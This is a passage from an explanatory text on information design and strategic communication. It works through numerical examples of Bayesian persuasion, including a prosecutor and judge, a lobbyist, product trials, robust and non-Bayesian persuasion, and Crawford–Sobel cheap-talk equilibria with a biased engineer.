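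The lobbyist would like the politician to move her policy by α for each unit of the state. If she is fully informed, she moves it by one, which is too much by 1 − α. If she is uninformed, she does not move it at all, which is too little by α. He prefers the smaller error, and the two are equal when α is one half, so the switch comes there.

Suppose ω is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and ω* is 2. Without a study, the politician sets the policy at 0.5.

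| | α = 0.75 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyist's ideal policy if ω is 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Lobbyist's ideal policy if ω is 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| His average payoff without a study | −0.281 | −1.281 |
| His average payoff with full disclosure | −0.156 | −1.406 |
| Change | +0.125 | −0.125 |

The variance of ω is 0.25, so the formula gives the same changes, 0.5 × 0.25 and −0.5 × 0.25. A study that is right 80 percent of the time would leave m at 0.8 or 0.2, with a variance of 0.09. It would change his payoff by +0.045 or −0.045, so it is never his best choice.

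The lobbyist with α = 0.25 would like the politician to learn that ω is 1, because she would then raise the policy from 0.5 to 1 and his payoff would rise by 1. But if she learned that ω is 0, she would lower the policy to 0 and his payoff would fall by 1.25. The prosecutor never faces such a loss, because the judge would acquit without any news, and bad news doesn't change that verdict.

The value of ω* does not affect the lobbyist's choice. Suppose ω* is 10 instead of 2, with α still at 0.75. The lobbyist is now much further from getting what he wants, so his average payoff without a study falls to −5.781. Full disclosure raises it to −5.656, again a gain of 0.125. The politician's policy averages 0.5 with or without a study, so no study can reduce the average distance between her policy and his ideal. Kamenica and Gentzkow call the loss from a high ω* a sunk cost.

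In this model the lobbyist pays for either a completely revealing study or none, yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry more than independent ones do. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest this may be because the audience is not fully rational, because lobbyists can distort the results afterwards, or because the real payoffs differ from those in the example. The last explanation seems most plausible to me, since many political decisions are choices between two options rather than matters of degree. If a regulator will either ban a product or leave it on the market, and the company cares only about avoiding the ban, the company is in the prosecutor's position. It does best with a study that is just convincing enough to keep the product on the market, so a slanted study is not by itself evidence that regulators are gullible.

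### When interests move closer

Kamenica and Gentzkow say that two players' preferences have become more aligned if, at every belief, the sender still prefers the receiver's choice to every action he used to prefer it to. If the sender's own payoffs stay the same, greater alignment never makes him worse off. The receiver may end up with more information or with less.

In the lobbyist's case, raising α from 0.25 to 0.75 takes the politician from no information to full information. Lowering ω* also brings the lobbyist's and the politician's preferred policies closer, but it doesn't change how much information the politician gets.

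In the courtroom, the prosecutor discloses less when the judge's interests are closer to his. Suppose the judge worries less about wrongful convictions, and her threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The prosecutor needs a posterior of only 0.4, so he lets his test match 45 of the 70 innocent defendants instead of 30. The judge convicts 75 defendants in 100, and the test clears only 25 innocent people instead of 40. If her threshold falls to 0.3, she convicts everybody without evidence, and the prosecutor stops investigating. His payoff is then at its maximum, but he gains nothing from persuasion. Earlier work on communication without commitment had generally found that people share more information when their interests are closer.

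The result is different when the sender's preferences move closer to the receiver's. Suppose the prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction, as before, plus ρ for each correct verdict. Over 100 trials, full disclosure loses him the 30 wrongful convictions he would get with his original best test, but gives him 30 more correct verdicts. He therefore reveals everything if ρ is above 1 and keeps the original test if ρ is below 1, so a slight concern for justice doesn't change what the judge learns.

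Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, explain the direction of this change. A sender discloses more when his payoff curve becomes more convex in a loose sense that they define. Whenever the straight line between two points on the old curve never dips below that curve, the line between the corresponding points on the new curve must not dip below the new curve either, and it must lie strictly above wherever the old line did. Adding a convex function to the sender's payoff always makes it more convex in this sense. The judge's expected payoff, which is the larger of μ and 1 − μ, is convex, so adding ρ times that payoff can never lead the prosecutor to disclose less.

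With two states, a change of this kind is necessary and sufficient for the sender to disclose at least as much at every prior. With more states, it guarantees only that he will not disclose strictly less. He may reveal more about low states and less about high ones, so the two rules cannot be ranked. Curello and Sinander identify the extra condition that rules this out, the *crater property*, which requires any valley in the original curve to be wide, shallow and steep-sided. Curves with a single bend from convex to concave satisfy it, but many others do not. They also show that no comparable result holds for changes in the prior, except in trivial cases.

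A rival source of information can also force the prosecutor to disclose more. In an example from *Constrained Information Design* (Doval and Skreta, 2021), the judge has time either to hear the prosecutor or to consult her own source, so he must offer her an investigation at least as useful as that source. Suppose her source is the laboratory test, which would make 80 of 100 verdicts correct. The prosecutor's investigation can then lead to at most 20 wrong verdicts. He gets the most convictions if all 20 are convictions of innocent people, so he chooses a test that matches all 30 guilty defendants and 20 innocent ones. The judge convicts these 50 people at a posterior probability of guilt of 0.6. The prosecutor gets 10 fewer convictions than he would without the rival source, and the judge gets 10 more verdicts right.

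Doval and Skreta prove that a sender with N states and K such constraints needs at most N + K posteriors. That bound is three here, but they show that two are enough. They also show that the sender can handle a constraint by adding it to his payoff with a weight and taking the concave closure of the sum. In this example the right weight is 1, so he acts like the prosecutor who values a correct verdict as much as a conviction.

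### The seller's free trial

A software company can decide how long a free trial lasts and which features it includes, and a car dealer can decide how long a test drive takes. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's version, the state ω is how well the product matches one customer, and the price is fixed. Let ω be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and suppose the customer buys if her expected match is at least 0.7. Before any trial, her expected match is 0.5, so she does not buy. The company wants to sell to as many customers as possible.

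If the trial revealed everything, the 30 percent of customers with a match above 0.7 would buy. The company can do better with a trial that reveals only whether the match is above 0.4. Customers above 0.4 have an average match of 0.7, which is just enough for them to buy, so 60 percent of customers buy.

No trial does better. Suppose a share s of customers buy after some trial. Their average match must be at least 0.7, and it cannot exceed 1 − s/2, the average among the best-matched share s of all customers. So 1 − s/2 ≥ 0.7, and s is at most 0.6. *Persuasion by Parts* (Jia, Wang and Xu, 2026) states the general rule for a receiver who acts when the expected state reaches a cutoff. The best disclosure rule pools the highest states, adding lower ones until the average falls to the cutoff.

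The product trial and the prosecutor's investigation share two properties, which Kamenica and Gentzkow prove for a wide class of problems. First, if one action is worst for the sender in every state, the receiver takes it only when she is certain that it is right for her. A customer who doesn't buy knows that her match is below 0.4, so she would not buy even if she learned its exact value. The acquitting judge knows the state itself, but the customer doesn't need to. Second, if the receiver is still uncertain when she takes an action that is better for the sender, she is typically indifferent between that action and another. The buyers here are indifferent, so on average they gain nothing from the product. Those with matches between 0.4 and 0.7 lose by buying, and their losses cancel the gains of the rest.

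Drawing the company's payoff over the expected match, instead of over the whole belief, overstates how many customers a trial can sell to. The curve is again a step, from 0 to 1 at 0.7. Its concave closure rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.7, 1), and its height at the prior mean of 0.5 is 0.5/0.7, or 0.714. No trial sells to 71.4 percent of customers, because everyone who did not buy would have to have an expected match of 0, and almost nobody has a match that bad. The customers below 0.4, for example, average 0.2.

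If every match were either 0 or 1, with even odds, the company could reach 71.4 percent, because there would be enough matches of 0 to screen out. The expected match is the same in both cases, but the distributions differ. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the closure over the expected state shows whether the sender can gain, but its height is only an upper limit on what he can get.

### Proving that a rule is the best one

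Later work shows how to check whether a proposed disclosure rule is the best one without comparing it with every other rule. *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion* (Dworczak and Martini, 2019) does this by attaching prices to beliefs. *The persuasion duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2024) attaches prices to states instead, and explains the idea with a story about a producer and a wholesaler.

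In the courtroom, the prosecutor is the producer and his raw material is 30 guilty defendants and 70 innocent ones. He groups them by test result, and the judge convicts everyone in a group if at least half of it is guilty. A group with a guilty share of μ therefore yields v(μ) convictions per head, where v(μ) is 1 if μ is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a wholesaler offers the prosecutor 2 convictions for each guilty defendant and 0 for each innocent one, which comes to 2μ per head. Since v(μ) is never above 2μ, the prosecutor can't get more convictions from any group than the wholesaler offers for it. The offer for all 100 defendants is 30 × 2 = 60, so no investigation can produce more than 60 convictions. One investigation produces exactly 60, so it is optimal.

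The prices also show that the prosecutor is limited by the number of guilty defendants. He has more innocent defendants than he can use, since 40 of them are acquitted, so one more would add no convictions. Replacing an innocent defendant with a guilty one would add two convictions.

The prices define the straight line 2μ, which touches the step at 0 and 0.5 and lies on or above it everywhere else. Dworczak and Kolotilin describe this as building the closure from outside, by lowering straight lines onto the curve, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow build it from inside, by joining points on the curve. At the prior, any line of the first kind is at least as high as any line of the second kind. If two such lines meet there, the first is as low as possible and the second is as high as possible.

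For the free trial, the price p(x) depends on the match x. It has to be a convex function that is never below the company's payoff. Let p(x) be 0 up to 0.4 and (x − 0.4)/0.3 from there on, so that it reaches 1 at the cutoff of 0.7 and 2 at a perfect match. For any trial,

share who buy ≤ average of p(expected match) ≤ average of p(match) = 0.6.

The first step holds because p is at least 1 wherever customers buy and never negative elsewhere. The second holds because p is convex, so replacing a group of matches with their average never raises the average value of p. The last figure is the area under p between 0.4 and 1, a triangle with base 0.6 and height 2. The trial that pools everyone above 0.4 sells to 60 percent, so it reaches the limit.

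Suitable prices always exist when there are finitely many states, each with positive prior probability. With infinitely many states they may not exist, but Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that they do if the sender's payoff never changes too steeply with the receiver's belief. The free trial violates this condition because the sender's payoff jumps at 0.7. The proof is still complete, because the condition only guarantees that suitable prices exist, and here they have already been found.

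### Where the method becomes hard

With two states, a belief is a single number, and the payoff can be drawn as a curve. With three, the beliefs form a triangle and the payoff is a surface above it. With more than three, the payoff can't be drawn. Jia and colleagues note that the best disclosure rule is also often hard to compute, even approximately.

The best disclosure rule can be complicated even with only two dimensions. Suppose a platform recommends products that differ in two characteristics, v and p, and its payoff is the expected value of v times the expected value of p. If (v, p) is equally likely to be (1, 3) or (3, 1), revealing which gives the platform 3, while concealing it gives 2 × 2 = 4. If the two possibilities are instead (1, 1) and (3, 3), revealing gives an average of 5 and concealing again gives 4. The platform therefore wants to reveal differences in the total, v + p,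 but conceal differences between products with the same total.

The pattern follows from the identity vp = ((v + p)² − (v − p)²)/4, which is convex in the sum and concave in the difference. In an example from *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (2026), the platform does best by revealing the exact value of v + p and nothing else. Products with the same sum are pooled, so there are infinitely many pools, one for each possible sum. Dworczak and Kolotilin find that the same conflict between disclosing a sum and hiding a difference underlies a "bait and switch" strategy in earlier work by Luis Rayo and Ilya Segal.

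The lobbyist and the free trial were manageable because the receiver's action depended only on the expected state. In *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences*, Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2022) study a receiver whose action may depend on other features of her beliefs. They assume that the state and the action are both single numbers, and that the receiver always has one best action and her payoff falls as she moves away from it in either direction. The sender then never needs a message that pools more than two states. The free trial can also work this way. If the company used the trial to tell a customer that her match was either 0.45 or 0.95, her expected match would be 0.7, and the company could pair all the matches above 0.4 in the same way.

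In other problems the pairing matters. Kolotilin and colleagues cite a model of bank stress tests in which the regulator takes the banks it wants investors to fund and pools the weakest with the strongest, the next weakest with the next strongest, and so on towards the middle. They also find that, under a further condition on payoffs, disclosing nothing is almost never optimal if there are three or more states. The lobbyist with a low α discloses nothing however many states there are, so his case depends on the special form of his payoffs.

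Another difficulty arises when no single investigator sees the whole state. Jia and colleagues consider a buyer who will adopt a system if the expected total score of its parts is at least 0. A separate supplier tests each part. Suppose there are two parts, and each independently scores 1 or −2 with even odds. A vendor who could see both scores would recommend adoption unless both were −2. The three equally likely totals in the recommended cases are 2, −1 and −1, which average 0, so the buyer would follow the recommendation and adopt with probability 3/4.

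With separate tests, a supplier can't use the other part's good score to offset its own part's bad one. If each supplier passes all its good parts and half its bad ones, the buyer adopts only when both parts pass, which happens with probability 9/16. The vendor does better if one supplier reports nothing and the other passes all its good parts and a fifth of its bad ones. The first part's expected score then stays at −0.5, while a pass raises the second's to 0.5. The total after a pass is 0, so the buyer adopts with probability 3/5, the highest that separate tests can achieve.

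Jia and colleagues prove that for any number of independent parts, the probability of adoption under the best separate tests is at least 1/36 of the square of the probability under a joint test. The constant is small, so the guarantee is weak in any particular case, but it does not get worse as the number of parts grows. The square is unavoidable because, even with two parts, separate tests sometimes achieve barely more than the square of the joint probability.

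The same method works with several receivers if the sender can only speak publicly, because they then share one posterior and he can plot his payoff against it. It also works with private messages if each receiver cares only about her own action and the sender's payoff is a sum with one part for each receiver, since he can solve a separate problem for each. It fails when he can send private messages to receivers who care about what the others do. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of an auction, a bidder's best bid depends on what she believes about the object and on how much she thinks her rivals know about it. Two disclosure rules can leave every bidder with the same beliefs about the object and still produce different bids, so the sender can't plot his payoff as a function of those beliefs.

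## The judge who knows more, errs, or sets the standard in advance

The blood test that wins the prosecutor 60 convictions leaves the judge's belief at exactly 0.5 after a match. To choose that test, he has to know that 0.5 is her threshold, that she has no evidence except his, and that she applies Bayes' rule correctly. Suppose he must still report whatever his investigation finds, but can no longer rely on all three of these assumptions.

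### A judge whose threshold he does not know

Suppose half of all judges convict if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, and the other half only if it is at least 0.9. The prosecutor chooses his investigation before he learns which kind of judge he will face. If he designs it so that a "guilty" result raises the probability of guilt to 0.5, 60 defendants in 100 get that result, but only half of the judges convict on it, so he averages 30 convictions. If he designs it to reach 0.9, only 0.3/0.9 of defendants, or 33.3 in 100, get that result, but every judge convicts them. He therefore orders the more thorough investigation, which incriminates about 5 percent of innocent defendants instead of 43 percent.

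If 70 percent of judges are lenient, aiming at 0.5 gives the prosecutor 0.7 × 60 = 42 convictions, so he goes back to the blood test. He is indifferent when 5/9 of judges are lenient, because both options then give him 33.3 convictions (5/9 × 60).

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their graphical method needs only one change, which is to average the prosecutor's payoff at each belief over whatever he does not know about the judge. Here v(μ) is the share of judges who convict at μ, so the curve has one step at 0.5 and another at 0.9. The prosecutor takes its concave closure as before. If judges' thresholds were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the curve would be the straight line v(μ) = μ, and every investigation would give him 30 convictions.

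A judge who convicts also need no longer be indifferent between convicting and acquitting, because a lenient judge who sees evidence meant for a strict one strictly prefers to convict. This evidence makes her verdicts right 96.7 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent when the prosecutor aims at 0.5.

### A judge with evidence of her own

The same approach works when the judge has private evidence. Suppose she orders her own laboratory test, the one that matches 80 percent of guilty defendants and 20 percent of innocent ones. Let μ be the probability of guilt on the prosecutor's evidence alone. A match multiplies the odds of guilt by 4, so she convicts if μ is at least 0.2. A clean result divides the odds by 4, so she convicts only if μ is at least 0.8.

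Between 0.2 and 0.8, she convicts exactly when her own test matches, which happens with probability 0.8μ + 0.2(1 − μ). This is 0.32 when μ is 0.2. At 0.8 she convicts whatever her test shows, so the prosecutor's payoff there is 1. Over a prior of 0.3, the concave closure is the line joining these two points. His best investigation leaves μ at 0.2 in five trials out of six and raises it to 0.8 in the sixth, for a conviction rate of

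5/6 × 0.32 + 1/6 × 1 = 0.433.

That is more than the 38 percent he would get if the judge relied only on her own test, but well below 60 percent. Her own test helps her, but the prosecutor's investigation still adds nothing to her accuracy, since she is right in 80 percent of trials with or without it.

To design this investigation, the prosecutor has to know how accurate the judge's test is. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, ask whether a sender can learn this kind of information by watching what receivers do. In their example, an online platform knows a product's quality and sees whether each customer buys, but cannot see what the customer read on a review site.

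In the courtroom, a prosecutor who knows who is guilty would vary μ from trial to trial and record how often the judge convicts. The judge's conviction rate for guilty defendants jumps from 0 to 80 percent when μ reaches 0.2, and to 100 percent at 0.8. For innocent defendants it jumps at the same points, from 0 to 20 percent and then to 100. The sizes of the jumps are the probabilities of each result of the judge's test. Vurankaya and Topcu's algorithm searches for such jumps and then settles on one disclosure rule. They prove that the total loss from not knowing the judge's source at the start grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks at least as fast as roughly T^(−1/4). At this rate, cutting the average loss to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds, which may be feasible for a platform with many customers but not for a prosecutor.

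### Preparing for a hostile witness

A prosecutor who cannot learn what else the judge will hear may prefer an investigation that guarantees him a minimum payoff. Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, imagine a witness who knows the truth, speaks after the prosecutor, and wants the mildest outcome for defendants.

Such a witness can sharply reduce the convictions the prosecutor gets from the blood test. The test matches 60 defendants, 30 of them guilty, and without the witness the judge would convict all 60. If the witness confirms the guilt of just one, the judge convicts him, but only 29 of the other 59 are guilty. That is less than half, so she acquits them all.

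A more accurate test does better against the witness. If it matches all 30 guilty defendants and x innocent ones, the witness can confirm the guilt of 30 − x. That leaves x guilty and x innocent defendants, whom the judge acquits if she breaks ties against the prosecutor. So the test guarantees him 30 − x convictions, which is highest when x = 0. Dworczak and Pavan conclude that full disclosure is the only *robust solution* in the original courtroom example. To find a robust solution, the sender keeps only the disclosure rules with the best worst case, then picks the one that does best if the circumstances are as he expects.

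With more than two states, the second step can matter. In their main example, half of defendants are innocent, a quarter have committed a misdemeanor and a quarter a felony. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 2/3. She gives the maximum sentence if a guilty defendant is at least as likely to have committed a felony as a misdemeanor, and a shorter one otherwise. The prosecutor wants long sentences. If prison terms range from 2 to 10 years, his options compare as follows.

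| Investigation | Average sentence, no witness | Average sentence, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Clears half of the innocent, pools everyone else | 7.5 years | 0 |
| Clears all the innocent, pools misdemeanors with felonies | 5 years | 3 years |
| Full disclosure | 3 years | 3 years |

The middle option is the robust solution. It guarantees as much as full disclosure and does better if no witness appears. In general, the prosecutor must separate two states if, at some belief mixing only those two, he would do strictly better by revealing everything.

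These results assume that almost anything could happen after the prosecutor speaks. If he is only slightly unsure about the judge, he loses much less. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) proves that in typical persuasion problems, a very small uncertainty about the receiver's preferences reduces the sender's payoff very little, though in some problems the loss is not small. In *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024), the receiver may choose any action that is nearly best for her, and the sender plans for the one that is worst for him. Suppose the judge might acquit whenever convicting would raise her expected payoff by less than 0.1. The prosecutor then needs a posterior of 0.55, and he still gets 54.5 convictions.

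### A judge who announces her standard first

The judge can also use the prosecutor's fear of acquittals to get better evidence, if she can bind herself to a standard before he chooses the investigation. She still minds both errors equally, so her own threshold is 0.5, but she commits to convicting only at some higher probability. He responds with the investigation that just meets her standard.

| Announced standard | Convictions per 100 trials | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
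|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 96.7 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

If the judge insists on certainty, she convicts on a result only if no innocent defendant ever gets it. The prosecutor would lose every conviction in the incriminated group by adding one innocent person to it. His best option is to incriminate all 30 guilty defendants and no one else, so she learns the truth in every trial. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that this works whenever both players can commit and one action is the worst for the sender in every state. The receiver threatens to take that action unless she is certain, and full disclosure is then an equilibrium.

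The judge would be tempted to relax her standard once the evidence arrived. Suppose she has announced a standard of 0.9, but the prosecutor brings a test that matches all 30 guilty defendants and 20 innocent ones. She is right 70 times in 100 if she keeps her word and acquits everybody, but 80 times if she convicts those who match. A prosecutor who expects her to give in will ignore the announcement. Her difficulty is like that of the informed prosecutor who draws a ball marked "innocent" and would rather say "guilty". Both do better if they can't change their minds. An appeal court might hold the judge to her standard by overturning convictions based on weaker evidence.

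Demanding certainty also backfires if no test can provide it. If the laboratory test is the best available, the judge never convicts and gets only 70 verdicts right instead of a possible 80. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) studies a receiver who commits to a more flexible rule, which may depend on both her posterior and the sender's disclosure rule. A judge who knew which tests were possible could promise to acquit everyone unless the prosecutor ordered the best one.

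If she does not know, she could use a quota, the kind of rule named in that work's subtitle. For example, she could commit to convicting exactly 30 percent of defendants, starting with those who face the strongest evidence. The prosecutor would then get 30 convictions from any investigation, so he would gain nothing by choosing a vague one, and even a slight concern for justice would lead him to choose the most accurate one. With the laboratory test, she would convict 30 of the 38 matching defendants, chosen at random, and get about 78 verdicts right. That is two fewer than if she convicted all 38, but eight more than if she demanded certainty.

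The prosecutor gets 60 convictions if he commits first and 30 if the judge does, though he controls the evidence in both cases. In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use this kind of comparison to separate the sender's two advantages in the standard model, having the information and making the first offer. They compare persuasion to an ultimatum game, in which the receiver can refuse the sender's proposal by ignoring his messages. They expect a more equal outcome if the players can both commit and negotiate over many rounds.

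They tested this by having language models play such games as rational, self-interested agents. In one version of long-term persuasion, OpenAI's o3 model played 12 games under each set of rules, and a player could get at most 0.67. The player whose offer ended the bargaining averaged 0.66 when the same side made every offer and 0.49 when the sides took turns. The experiment supports the reasoning about who moves first, but it doesn't show that real judges and prosecutors could bargain this way.

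### A judge who dreads convicting the innocent

A judge may hold a strict standard sincerely. Robertson (2018), in *Wrongful Conviction, Persuasion and Loss Aversion*, gives her 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for acquitting a guilty defendant and −λ for convicting an innocent one. Convicting is worth μ − λ(1 − μ) to her and acquitting is worth 1 − μ, so she convicts when

μ ≥ (1 + λ)/(2 + λ).

Robertson averages several experimental estimates of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, and sets λ at 2.75. The threshold is then 15/19, or about 0.79. The prosecutor gets 38 convictions instead of 60, and the number of innocent people convicted falls from 30 to 8. However large λ is, he gets more convictions than the 30 that full disclosure would bring.

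This judge is right in 92 trials out of 100, but by her own reckoning she gains nothing from the investigation, because the prosecutor again designs it to just meet her threshold. The judge who announced a standard of 0.9 did gain, because her own threshold was lower than that.

The prosecutor loses much more by underestimating the judge's loss aversion than by overestimating it. If he thinks λ is 2, he aims at 0.75, and she acquits everybody. If he thinks it is 3, he aims at 0.8 and gets 37.5 convictions, only 0.5 fewer than the best possible. Robertson suggests that privately teaching judges about the harm of wrongful convictions could help prevent them. But prosecutors who didn't know about the lessons would keep bringing evidence that was now too weak, and guilty defendants would go free as well, so it would be better to teach the judges publicly.

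### Starting from different beliefs

The prosecutor and the judge may also disagree about how many defendants are guilty. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, assume that each knows the other's prior and that they agree on how likely each result is if the defendant is guilty and if he is innocent. Evidence then multiplies both players' odds of guilt by the same factor, so either player's posterior determines the other's. The prosecutor can't produce any distributions of their beliefs that he couldn't produce with a shared prior, but he and the judge may disagree about how often each result will occur.

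In the courtroom example, the difference in priors changes how many convictions the prosecutor expects, but not which investigation he chooses. Suppose he thinks that half of defendants are guilty, while the judge thinks 30 percent are. He still wants the test that matches all the guilty and 3 in 7 of the innocent, because only her prior determines what convinces her. He expects 71 convictions in 100 trials, and she expects 60.

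Disagreement matters more when the receiver's action varies continuously with her belief. If a judge punishes in proportion to the probability of guilt and shares the prosecutor's prior, no investigation changes the average penalty. But if the prosecutor thinks half of defendants are guilty and she thinks 30 percent are, he expects full disclosure to raise her average penalty from 30 to 50 percent of the maximum.

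Alonso and Câmara show that a sender can usually gain by providing information even to a receiver who is already more optimistic than he is, when there are at least three states and the receiver's action equals the state she expects. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so he expects a benefit of 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so she expects 1.7 and puts in that much effort.

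The politician expects a full test to disappoint the bureaucrat and lower average effort to 1.1. The politician instead orders a test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, effort falls to 1.5. If it is not, the bureaucrat thinks 2 is much more likely than 1, and effort rises to 1.83. The politician expects this test to raise average effort to 1.8, because the politician gives the second result a probability of 0.9. The bureaucrat gives it only 0.6 and expects the average to stay at 1.7.

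### A judge who updates wrongly

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) analyses receivers whose belief after any evidence is a fixed function D of the correct posterior ν. A receiver with a different prior is one example. The sender plots his payoff at D(ν) against ν and takes the concave closure of that curve.

For example, a conservative judge moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. If χ is the weight she leaves on the prior, her belief is

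D(ν) = χ × 0.3 + (1 − χ)ν.

With χ at 0.5, evidence that should raise the judge's belief in guilt to 0.5 raises it only to 0.4, and she acquits. To raise it to 0.5, the prosecutor needs evidence that would justify a belief of 0.7.

| Weight on the prior (χ) | Correct posterior needed | Convictions per 100 trials | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 52.9 | 77.1 |
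| 0.5 | 0.7 | 42.9 | 87.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 31.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.75 | impossible | 0 | 70 |

Up to a point, the judge's error helps her. It has the same effect as announcing a high standard, and she is not tempted to relax it because she is unconvinced. But once χ passes 5/7, even proof of guilt leaves her belief in guilt below 0.5, and the prosecutor cannot get her to convict. De Clippel and Zhang find a similar benefit for a customer with a bias against a product, since the seller has to recommend it to fewer badly matched buyers. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that persuasion never leaves a receiver with a linear bias worse off than no persuasion. This holds for the conservative judge because her error pulls her towards acquittal, the verdict she would have given without persuasion. If she still convicts, a judge who updated correctly would convict too.

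Other errors do harm the receiver. A judge who neglects base rates gives too little weight to the prior. In a standard model of this error, she raises the prior odds of guilt to a power below 1 before combining them with the evidence. The prior odds are 3/7, or 0.43, and with a power of one half she treats them as 0.65. The prosecutor can then let his test match 65 percent of innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants, he gets about 76 convicted, and only 54 of the judge's verdicts are right, compared with 70 if she had seen no evidence.

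He can do better still by first presenting a report with no information about guilt, if the judge treats her belief after reading it as a new prior. The empty report moves her odds from 0.43 to 0.65. When the real evidence arrives, she neglects the base rate again and treats the odds as 0.81. He can now use a test that matches 81 percent of innocent defendants, and he gets about 87 convictions. Azrieli and Das (2025) show in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that releasing information in stages can help a sender in several settings where the receiver's updating is distorted, although it never helps against a Bayesian receiver.

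A prosecutor who wants only convictions always prefers a less conservative judge to a more conservative one. De Clippel and Zhang show that this may not hold when the sender also cares about the state. In their example, an employee, Abe, gathers information for a manager, who can give a new project to him or his colleague Bob, or drop it. Abe wants the project to go ahead only if it is likely to succeed, but the manager will choose Bob if she is more than 80 percent confident of success. Abe therefore keeps his good news vague enough that she is only 80 percent confident. If she is slightly conservative (χ = 0.1), he can give her more accurate news without raising her confidence above 80 percent, and his expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.30.

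## The biased adviser whose words cost nothing

The prosecutors so far have all had to report whatever their investigations found, but many advisers don't have to. Suppose a city can spend up to 100 million dollars on flood defences, and only its engineer knows how much it needs. He always wants to spend 5 million more than the city needs. He cannot prove what he knows, and nobody can hold him to a promise to be honest. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a receiver, here the mayor, can learn from such an adviser.

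Let the state θ be the amount needed, as a share of the 100 million, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The mayor chooses an amount a. Her payoff is −(a − θ)², so she wants to spend exactly what the city needs. The engineer's payoff is −(a − θ − b)², so he wants to spend b more than the city needs. His bias b is 0.05.

### Why full honesty fails

If the mayor believed every figure, an engineer who knew that the city needed 0.40 would ask for 0.45. The mayor could subtract 0.05 from every request, but then he would ask for 0.50. Whatever she subtracts, he adds back, plus another 0.05. So there is no equilibrium in which she learns the exact amount.

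The argument assumes that the engineer can exaggerate by a small amount. In an example from *Lecture 4* of the same MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024), the state can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so the smallest possible lie is 0.25. If b is below 0.125, that lie would move spending further from his ideal than the truth would, so he is honest. If b is 0.1875, he lies. When the city needs nothing, he wants to spend 0.1875, and claiming 0.25 brings spending closer to that than the truth does.

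### Intervals that grow by 4b

The engineer can still be credible if he is vague. If he reveals only which of several intervals contains the state, the mayor spends the midpoint of that interval, because all the states in it are equally likely.

At the boundary between two intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between the two midpoints. If he preferred the higher one, he would also prefer it when the state was slightly below the boundary, and he would falsely report the upper interval. His ideal amount, which is b above the boundary, is therefore the same distance d from both midpoints. The lower midpoint is d − b below the boundary, and the upper midpoint is d + b above it. Each distance is half the length of its interval, so the lower interval has length 2(d − b) and the upper one 2(d + b). Each interval is thus 4b longer than the one below it.

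If there are N intervals and the first has length L, the lengths add up to

NL + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

L must be positive, so an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With b = 1/20, this expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the engineer can use at most three. With three, the first interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 0.133, and the others have lengths 0.333 and 0.533. The boundaries are at 0.133 and 0.467.

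The mayor's expected loss is the variance that remains after she hears the message. An interval of length L has variance L²/12 and occurs with probability L, so it adds L³/12 to her loss. When b is 0.05, there are three equilibria.

| Intervals | Boundaries | Amounts the mayor may spend | Mayor's loss | Engineer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | none | 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 or 0.7 | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
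| 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |

In the last of these, the mayor learns much more from a small budget request than from a large one, because an engineer who always wants to spend more has little reason to ask for too little.

As the bias b grows, the best available equilibrium has fewer intervals. The maximum falls from seven intervals at b = 0.01 to two at b = 0.1, and the mayor's loss rises from 0.0033 to 0.0308. Two intervals require 4b to be less than 1, so the engineer conveys nothing once b reaches 1/4.

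Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium consists of intervals like these. For any two amounts that the engineer can get the mayor to spend, there is a state at which the engineer is indifferent between them. At higher states he prefers the larger amount, and at lower states the smaller one, so the states that lead to each amount form an interval. At the state where he is indifferent, both players' ideal amounts lie between the two, and these ideals are b apart. The two amounts must therefore be at least b apart, which leaves room for only finitely many. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

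The mayor could do better by letting the engineer decide. He would overspend by exactly b, so her loss would be b², or 0.0025, compared with 0.0159 if she listens to him and decides herself. In this example she should keep the decision only if b is above 0.289, a bias large enough to make his advice worthless.

### Which equilibrium to expect

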